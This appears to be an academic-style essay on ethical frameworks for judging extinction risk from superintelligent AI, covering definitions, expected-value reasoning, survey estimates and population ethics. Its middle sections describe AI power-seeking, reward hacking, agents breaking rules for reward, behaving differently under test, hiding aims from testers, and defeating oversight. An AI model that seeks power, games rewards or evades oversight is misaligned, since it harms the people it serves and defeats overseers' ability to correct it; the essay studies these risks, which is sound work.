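# Philosophical and Ethical Frameworks for Extinction Risk from Superintelligent AI

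## Superintelligence, extinction and the parts of an ethical framework

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies want to build one, and some researchers think it could kill everyone on Earth. Philosophers and bioethicists have tools for thinking about danger, but they developed most of them for smaller dangers, such as those of surgery and drug trials. Anyone making decisions about superintelligence needs these tools to judge whether it is permissible to build a machine that might kill everyone, and how to find out whether it would.

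Influential people and groups already disagree in public about whether to build superintelligence and how fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, that holding back would deprive humanity of this, and that building too fast is reckless. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, with 71,390 signatures, demands a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom responds to calls for a halt by arguing that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it would remain if everyone accepted the same facts.

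### Superintelligence and existential catastrophe

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how many tasks a system must outperform humans on. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, though its October 2025 press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses only "most". *Hyper intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, gives a common version, "virtually all domains of interest", which is meant to exclude machines that outperform people only within a bounded set of tasks. The stricter wording is better for thinking about extinction, since a system that outperforms humans on most tasks could still lack the one ability it would need to overpower anyone. Bostrom sets no threshold, because his argument does not depend on one. None of these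 definitions requires the machine to be conscious or to wish anyone harm.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves prefers to define the catastrophe of extinction as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than as the end of the human species. She specifies "premature" because humanity will certainly end some day, if only with the heat death of the universe. She doesn't limit the definition to the human species because it would be no cause for concern in itself if our descendants evolved into a different one.

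Even this leaves out disasters that might be about as bad. A nuclear war could leave a few survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild, or a dictatorship could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The term existential catastrophe covers all of these. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and the essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses his wording. Greaves considers defining it instead as any event roughly as bad as early extinction, or worse. That definition works only for people who think early extinction would be enormously bad, and some philosophers do not. Here, existential catastrophe simply means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

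The word "permanent" also makes it hard to tell when an existential catastrophe has happened. Shortly after a world dictatorship took power, for example, nobody could be sure that it would last. Greaves also imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which leads through a chain of accidents to a dictatorship a century later. If only actual outcomes count, the kind act was itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd, and so leans towards definitions based on what one could have expected beforehand. Extinction is a clearer case, because it has definitely happened once the last person dies.

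### Who counts as human

Whether extinction has happened depends on who counts as human. Bostrom proposed in 2013 that "humanity" should mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. On that definition, humanity might count as surviving even if an AI killed all 8 billion of us and carried on by itself. Ord likewise extends the word to any new kind of moral agent we create. Greaves requires whatever replaces us to be sentient as well as intelligent, but accepts that a machine that felt nothing could replace us without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

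In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests such definitions on imagined cases. In one, a catastrophe spares a man and a woman who can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. The table applies four definitions to her cases and, in the last row, to a machine that has no experiences.

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Earth-originating life, intelligent and sentient | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
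|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people survive and cannot rebuild | Survives | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| A virus removes everyone's reason | Survives | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | Survives | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| Conscious AI replaces all humans | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| AI without experiences replaces all humans | Extinct | Survives, if the machine counts as life | Extinct | Extinct |

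The last column gives the definition that Finneron-Burns defends. She objects that Bostrom and Ord seem to care only about what humans can do, not about humans as such, and that anyone who thinks this way has little reason to object when something else does it better. At least one philosopher, Derek Shiller, has taken this view to its logical conclusion, arguing in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. To explain why human bodies should matter, Finneron-Burns borrows Bernard Williams's idea that who writes the music makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos but may matter to us. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that ethics should be impartial between species. Her definition also has an awkward result in the third row, where humanity counts as already extinct although billions of people are alive. "Existential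 catastrophe" seems a better name for that case.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that two people can both oppose "human extinction" while one wants to preserve our species and the other to replace it. Torres calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains the terms. Here, human extinction means the permanent end of *Homo sapiens* with no successors, unless a wider sense is stated.

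### Four parts of a framework

An ethical framework for a decision like this one has four parts, and people often fail to address each other's arguments because they are defending different parts.

A theory of what is good ranks outcomes from better to worse. The ranking depends on whether extinction is bad only because of the harm to the people who die (the equivalence view) or also because of what is lost once no one is left (the further-loss view), and on whether people who might never be born count at all. The choice of theory also affects how to prioritize between extinction risk and present harms, since that dispute depends largely on how much a possible future life weighs against a life someone could save today. Bostrom explicitly adopts one theory of the good in his paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist and leaving future generations for later work.

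An account of what is right says which acts are permissible, and the act with the best outcome may not be among them. A company that secretly put a safe and effective medicine in a town's water might make everyone healthier and still wrong every person who drank it. Contractualism is one such account. It holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could be reasonably rejected by someone affected. Whether launching a superintelligent AI is wrong therefore depends on whether people have a reasonable complaint against it, whatever the total benefits and harms.

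When the outcome is uncertain, neither part is enough, and a framework also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. For example, if a £500 bicycle has a 4% chance of being stolen this year, the expected loss is £20, so the rule applied to money alone favours going without insurance that costs £30.

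A courier who could not afford another bicycle might sensibly buy the insurance anyway, for one of two reasons. Perhaps the courier would lose their job without the bicycle, which would be much worse than losing £500. The rule is then fine, but the values used in it were wrong. Or perhaps the values were right and the rule needs changing, because a sensible person gives extra weight to the worst outcome. The same choice between changing the values and changing the rule arises repeatedly with extinction. Unlike the courier, an insurer with 10,000 bicycles on its books can expect its losses per bicycle to be close to the average, whereas humanity can go extinct only once.

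Greaves separates values from decision rules in this way, using expected value but inviting readers to substitute another rule if they prefer. The precautionary principle is one alternative. The decision-rule part of a framework also includes limits on how much a tiny probability can influence a choice, and methods for acting under moral uncertainty, when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. The model of superintelligence as a risky medical treatment belongs here too, because it is about a patient deciding whether to have an operation that may be fatal to treat a disease that will otherwise kill them.

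The remaining part of an ethical framework is the procedure, which settles who decides. The rules of medical research are mainly procedural, because they require a committee's review and the subject's consent rather than leaving the decision to the researcher alone. Of the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's statement, public support concerns the authority to decide, while scientific consensus on safety concerns risk. In a US poll that the institute released in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll is some evidence of what Americans want, but it does not show that a poll is the right way to decide or that Americans may decide for everyone else.

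One can agree with a person's reasoning and still deny that the decision is theirs. The media scholar Dave Karpf does roughly this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, instead propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither the companies nor national governments. They argue, in part, that inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

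### The test case

A hypothetical decision helps compare what each tool implies. Eight billion people are alive. A decision-maker can launch a superintelligence now, with a 5% risk of human extinction, or in ten years, with a 1% risk. If the launch succeeds, it ends most disease and ageing. If it fails, everyone dies and only a machine remains. The machine has no experiences and creates nothing that does, so the example leaves out the question of whether AI could be a worthy successor to humanity.

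In the small-probability variant, the risk is one in a million now and zero after ten years. All of these numbers are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of the real danger.

A first calculation counts only deaths. Launching now brings an expected 400 million deaths, which is 5% of 8 billion. Launching in ten years brings an expected 80 million if the population stays the same size, but people would keep dying of other causes during the wait. Bostrom puts present deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years, which raises the total for the later launch to about 700 million. If a successful launch prevented every ordinary death from the first day, launching now would therefore bring fewer expected deaths, 400 million rather than 700 million. But no cure would reach everyone that fast. The two totals are equal if success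 prevents about half of the ordinary deaths in that decade.

This calculation combines expected value with a very crude theory of the good that counts only deaths. It treats the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child as equally bad, and gives no weight to the extra years that cured people would enjoy or to the people who would never be born if humanity ended. If future generations are included, the additional four percentage points of extinction risk may outweigh everything else. In the variant, launching now brings an expected 8,000 deaths, about as many as now occur every 70 minutes, compared with the same 620 million from waiting. Launching now is clearly better if only deaths count, but including future generations can make the choice hard again.

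The test case leaves out a lot. It assumes a single launch on a single day, as Bostrom does, though he grants that the real process may be gradual. It also assumes one decision-maker with no rivals, whereas Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between governments, in which each has reason to fear that the others will not wait. Finally, it treats the risk as a given number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how carefully people build it. That criticism is fair, and the drop from 5% to 1% captures only a little of it, because the case does not specify what anyone does during the ten years.

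The analysis takes these steps, in this order:

1. Describe the scenario and estimate its probability.
2. Decide what would be bad about extinction.
3. Check whether the reasoning still holds when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.
4. Apply the precautionary principle.
5. Ask whether anyone may impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it.
6. Compare the launch with a risky treatment for a patient who will otherwise die.
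7. Compare it with an experiment on human subjects, and apply the rules for those.
8. Set the extinction risk against harms that people are suffering now.
9. Reach a decision where the earlier steps point in different directions.
10. Judge whether the literature behind the tools is good enough to rely on.

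## Describing the scenario and estimating its probability

The test case puts the risk of launching now at 5% without describing how everyone would die. An ethical analysis needs that description. If a machine releases a virus that kills everyone within a week, nobody has time to object or to shut the machine down. If machines take over the farmland and people starve over several years, they may suffer more, but they also have more time to stop the takeover. It also matters whether anyone chose the risk, because someone who knowingly gambles with other people's lives is more to blame than someone who could not have foreseen the danger.

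### Who dies, how, and whether anyone chose it

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who intended the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. In the unintended scenario, robots gain legal rights, come to dominate the economy and cover farmland with solar panels because this pays better than growing food. Most of the remaining humans starve. In the institutional scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and tries to use its private vaccine to bargain, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

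Sorting by intention overlooks that a person can choose to risk killing people without intending to kill them, as the decision-maker in the test case does. If the machine then killed everyone on purpose, Critch and Tsimerman would classify the deaths as intended by the AI, but the decision-maker would still be responsible for launching it.

Scenarios also differ in pace. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040, when fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate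 nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

A thought experiment like this shows that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It also leads more naturally to a permanent collapse than to extinction, since a collapse could leave survivors. The difference between accumulative and decisive catastrophes matters for ethics because an accumulative one has no launch day, and thousands of people would each have contributed a little to it. The test case is a decisive catastrophe in which the machine kills everyone within days as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, and only the decision-maker chose the risk.

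### The power-seeking argument

Why would a machine do that if nobody wanted it to? The usual answer is the power-seeking argument, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review by way of four questions. Their questions correspond to four premises:

1. Some advanced AI systems will seek power.
2. Some of those systems will get it.
3. The result will be catastrophic for humans.
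4. People will build and deploy such systems anyway.

The reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or buy computers, and it could prove nothing if someone switched it off. According to what philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis, certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with a wide variety of final goals. Some critics accept only some of the proposed subgoals. The legal scholar Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, questions whether advanced AI needs goals of its own at all. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that what matters is which goals future systems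 will actually have, and that training will constrain these. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument would improve if its defenders paid more attention to those goals.

AI systems might gain power in several ways. A superintelligence could invent weapons, run disinformation campaigns or make a fortune on the stock market. Systems no smarter than people could still gain power through their numbers, because software is easy to copy. Humans might also hand over control, as an army might do with its drones.

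A powerful AI system would be catastrophic if it competed with humans for resources or disempowered them to stop them interfering. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the monstrous ones. The orthogonality thesis holds instead that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept that this may be true of skill at choosing means to an end, but deny that such skill alone would make a machine dangerous. Bales and colleagues reply that human history is full of intelligent people who threatened whole populations and never reformed morally. This reply seems right to me, because intelligence has not reliably made people kind and there is no obvious reason why it should do more for machines.

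People might build such systems anyway because they don't believe in the danger, or because rival companies and governments are racing them. Sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker reply that humans design AI systems and can design them to be safe. Companies also have a commercial motive to make them safe, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. But developers train these systems by rewarding good results, which can produce behaviour the developers didn't intend. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect shields as protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

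These are harmless failures in games, but newer evidence is more worrying. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. As evidence, they cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently in tests. This weakens the reply that developers will notice a dangerous system before they release it.

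### Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

The danger would be greater if AI systems went from human level to far beyond it before anyone could react. The singularity hypothesis predicts that this will happen because, once AI can contribute to AI research, each generation will help build a better one and progress will become very fast. The philosopher David Chalmers bases his version on a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his version, Bostrom compares the effort going into improving AI with the difficulty of improving it further. He expects the effort to grow as AI systems contribute more, while the difficulty stays level or falls.

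The philosopher David Thorstad rejects both versions. According to Bales and colleagues, he argues that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low are either unconvincing or do not lead to an explosion. Thorstad also argued in 2022, on empirical grounds, that the rapid growth in AI capabilities would soon level off.

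Long-run growth in AI capability depends heavily on whether gains stay proportional from one generation to the next. If each generation designs a successor that is 10% more capable, capability grows almost elevenfold after 25 generations. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

Bales and colleagues add that the thesis makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that one can multiply. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, so "10% harder" means nothing on it. If intelligence can only be ranked in this way, nobody can state the thesis. But they note that Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold forever, only for enough steps to get far beyond human level.

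The levelling-off has not happened so far. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) describes this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* but remains sceptical about self-improvement. He argues that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but none has shown a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

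Many people who work on the technology are less confident that the missing step is far away. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond human control. The employees know the work at first hand, but the companies' belief doesn't prove that automation is close. Thorstad's doubts about proportionality therefore still stand, but his forecast of an early plateau looks much weaker. Even if he is right about both, large numbers of human-level systems could still acquire power.

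### Multiplying the ways to survive

None of this yields a probability. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, get one by listing the ways in which humanity could survive and asking how likely each is to fail. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
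- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

AI research is attracting large amounts of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need rivals to cooperate and would have to last for thousands of years. Alignment is difficult because companies want AI workers that will help them against other companies, so the systems' goals will conflict with those of some humans from the start. Oversight relies on fallible people and off switches, and even small risks add up over a long enough period.

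Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the method multiplies their probabilities of failure. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier stories having failed. If every story has a 50% chance of succeeding, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives this and four other sets of estimates from the paper. The last column shows the risk once extremely powerful AI exists, so it uses only alignment and oversight.

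| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction overall | Destruction once powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

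The last column matters for the test case because a decision-maker with a superintelligence ready to launch is already past both plateaus. The moderate optimist thinks a launch would be 25% likely to end in destruction, even though their overall estimate of 6.25% is close to the test case's 5%. To reduce the risk of a launch to 5%, alignment and oversight would each need about a 78% chance of success, and to reduce it to 1%, they would each need 90%.

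Multiplying the estimates also magnifies disagreement. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues still conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk no higher than 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with both make such confidence hard to defend. Their "destruction" also includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of human autonomy, so the figure for extinction alone would be lower.

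### When the stories depend on each other

An easy mistake with this method is to estimate each story separately and then multiply as if the stories were unrelated. Suppose that alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing, but both depend on whether AI systems can hide their aims from testers. There is an even chance that they can. If they can, each story fails with 90% probability, and if they cannot, with 10%. The chance that both fail is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 41% rather than 25%. With the plateau estimates unchanged, the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 10.25%. If a single shared cause made all four stories fail or succeed together, the risk would be 50%.

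Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, as long as people supply conditional probabilities. In the example, the correct probability of oversight failing once alignment has failed is 82%, not 50%. Cappelen and colleagues note that the two stories share difficulties, since an AI in conflict with humanity is both badly aligned and harder to control.

Dependence can also lower the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues think that a frightening accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban. If no ban comes, the reason may be that oversight was good enough to prevent accidents. On this reasoning, one might cut the chance of oversight failing from 50% to 30%, which lowers the total to 3.75%. But Cappelen and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of this reasoning. They describe a case in which a safety technology saves a city from a powerful AI in 2030, so no ban follows, and in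 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The total also depends on how many stories are on the list. Adding a fifth story, "something else saves us", would halve the moderate optimist's figure if it also had a 50% chance. The method is most useful for helping two people with very different totals find out which story they disagree about.

### Surveys and personal estimates

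Another approach is to ask experts. Much of the debate still relies on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

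More recent samples are smaller or less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience of a public event at Harvard, before the event. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their question included the word "unimpeded", so the result does not show that experts have become ten times more worried. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them work on the problem because they think it is serious, so they are also a selected group.

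Other surveys leave out probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not a prominent concern. This is compatible with the 2023 results. A researcher could put the probability of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening.

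Critics have also objected to the wording of the 2023 question, including in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One problem is that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 5% is extinction.

Personal estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company and, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite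 safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects older estimates ranging from below 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

### What the numbers measure

These figures are degrees of belief. A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, since there are no past cases and nobody would be left to record the result. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific without having data behind it. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measurement, but it is no reason to think that the true risk is lower.

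People also drop the conditions on estimates when they repeat them. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, but Shendruk restates it as the chance of destruction "by 2030". Estimates also cover different periods. The 2023 question quoted above has no deadline, and Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, while 5% over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year. Most estimates also already include the chance that people will act to reduce the danger, but someone deciding whether to launch needs to know the risk if they launch. The test case therefore can't use any survey result directly, and its 5% matches the survey's median only by coincidence.

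Some authors therefore prefer ranges. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four survival stories between a 5% and a 25% chance, which implies a risk of destruction between 32% and 81%. (They print 24% for the lower figure, but a 75% chance of failure multiplied across four stories gives 32%.) A range shows how uncertain someone is, though it can be too wide to settle a decision. The researcher Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded in 2023 only that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

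Others give no figure. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented events are scarce, and leaves probabilities to separate work. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier estimate of his, 46%. Words like "meaningful" avoid false precision, but two people can agree on such a word when one means 2% and the other 40%. Anyone who refuses to use probabilities needs another way to make decisions, such as the precautionary principle.

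### Whether this is a low-probability risk

Most of these estimates are too high to count as tiny probabilities. The median researcher in 2023, Cappelen and colleagues, Hubinger and Nanda all give figures of 5% or more, though some of those figures include outcomes short of extinction. That is about as likely as the theft of the courier's bicycle, and people insure against such risks without any special theory of tiny probabilities.

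For a committed sceptic, extinction from superintelligent AI is a low-probability case. Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and LeCun puts the probability below 0.01%, which is consistent with the one in a million used in the small-probability variant. But the strong optimist's estimate of 0.01% is a hundred times higher than one in a million, and even that estimate requires 90% confidence in each of four separate ways to survive.

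Even when the total risk is large, one person may change it very little. If the risk is 10%, an engineer who joins a safety team may lower it by only one in a million. Whether that is worth a career depends on how to weigh a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss. The same is true of a vote, donation or month of work that makes a very small difference to a large danger.

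## Deciding what would be bad about extinction

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible if a machine killed 8 billion people. Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides the suffering and deaths would be bad, and the answer affects how much people should give up to reduce the risk. In *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, Kellis and Torres (2025) imagine two worlds, World A with 11 billion people and World B with 10 billion. An identical catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. They ask whether the catastrophe is worse in World B.

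Torres sorts views about what would be bad about extinction by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The distinction is like that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both.

On equivalence views, only Going Extinct can be bad, so the two catastrophes are equally bad. On further-loss views, the catastrophe in World B is worse because it also prevents everything later people would have done and enjoyed. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better than one with them, so they see the emptiness of World B as an improvement, however horrifying the killing was. The classification is useful whether or not Torres is right that philosophers have neglected these questions, which critics dispute.

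### Equivalence views

In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson defended an equivalence view from within utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much happiness as possible. He thought happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it. If a couple decide against having a child, no child misses out on a happy life, so the decision harms nobody. The same is true if every couple decides this and humanity dies out. Narveson held a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

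Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in 2017 using contractualism. She considered four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause the living pain and early death, and traumatise them. In the version she uses, people can object to a principle only because of what it does to someone. She therefore accepts the two reasons that concern harm to the living, and rejects the prevention of births and the loss of civilisation and rational life.

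People who knew that nobody would survive could suffer considerable trauma, without the comfort, available after ordinary disasters, that the world will go on. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines people learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their own natural deaths. They would live as long as before, but he expects that many would lose interest in things they had cared about, such as finding a cure for cancer. An equivalence theorist can therefore think World B's catastrophe somewhat worse than World A's if its victims knew that nobody would survive. Victims would have little time for such despair in the test case, but they could endure years of it if machines slowly took over the farmland.

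Person-affecting views face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a company launches an AI that makes everyone richer now but poisons the soil, so that people born 150 years later live to 40 instead of 80. The launch also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so none of the people born 150 years later would have existed without it. Since their short lives are still worth living, the launch is not worse for any of them. A person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to regret the poisoned soil, a conclusion few people can believe.

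One reply is to add a second principle, which is that if there will be people in 150 years anyway, it is better that they live well, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, there is still no reason to make sure that there are any people then. Kellis and Torres describe one similar approach to health care, which would look after the people who will in fact be born without neglecting current patients.

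The philosopher John Broome showed why this reply is hard to state consistently. A couple might have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or a different child with a very good life. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with a child are exactly as good as the childless one, and so as each other. But the second principle implies that the world with the very good life is better than the one with the fairly good life. Defenders can answer that the childless world is neither better nor worse than the others, nor exactly as good, much as a career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law, even after a small pay rise for lawyers. That restores consistency, but it leaves them unable to rank extinction against survival except by its effects on the living.

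Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge a premise shared by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that people who are never born cannot be harmed by this and so have no claim to exist. In their view, neither theory requires this premise. Parfit suggested, for example, that being brought into existence can be good for a person even if never existing would not have been worse for them. But if possible people do have claims to exist, everyone who uses contraception leaves some of those claims unmet, so the claims must be weak enough for ordinary reasons to override them. It is then unclear how strongly they count against extinction, except by being so numerous.

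### Parfit's comparison and the total view

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. He expected most people to find the difference between peace and that war greater than the difference between the two wars. Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) recounts that he thought the difference between the two wars was greater. The 80 million survivors could rebuild civilisation, and their descendants might live for millions of years.

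On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who might never be born. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population and an average lifetime of 100 years. That is 62,500 times as many people as are alive now. If their lives would be good, the total view implies that their absence would be far worse than the deaths of everyone living.

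Parfit also found what many consider the most serious problem for the total view. A world of 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each with a well-being of 100, has a total well-being of 1 trillion. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being of 1, has a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

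Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, arguing that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers or underestimate how good a life worth living is. Others change the theory. They might subtract a critical level of, say, 10 from each person's well-being, so that a barely good life with a well-being of 1 contributes minus 9 and the huge population comes out far worse. But then adding enough people with mildly good lives is worse than adding a few people in agony, which seems no better. Averaging well-being instead of adding it up also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but implies that it would be bad to add a very happy person to a population of even happier ones.

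In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists agreed in print that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be acceptable. The conclusion also matters less for extinction than for population policy, where the choice may be between a smaller, happier population and a larger, less happy one. Extinction would be a great loss if a long future full of very good lives is much better than no future at all. The critical-level theory supports this belief as well.

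It matters more whether future lives would be good. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is to decide how much weight to give extinction risk. If future lives contained more misery than happiness, the total view would count their absence as a gain, and the gain would be greater if the future were larger.

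### Losing more than people

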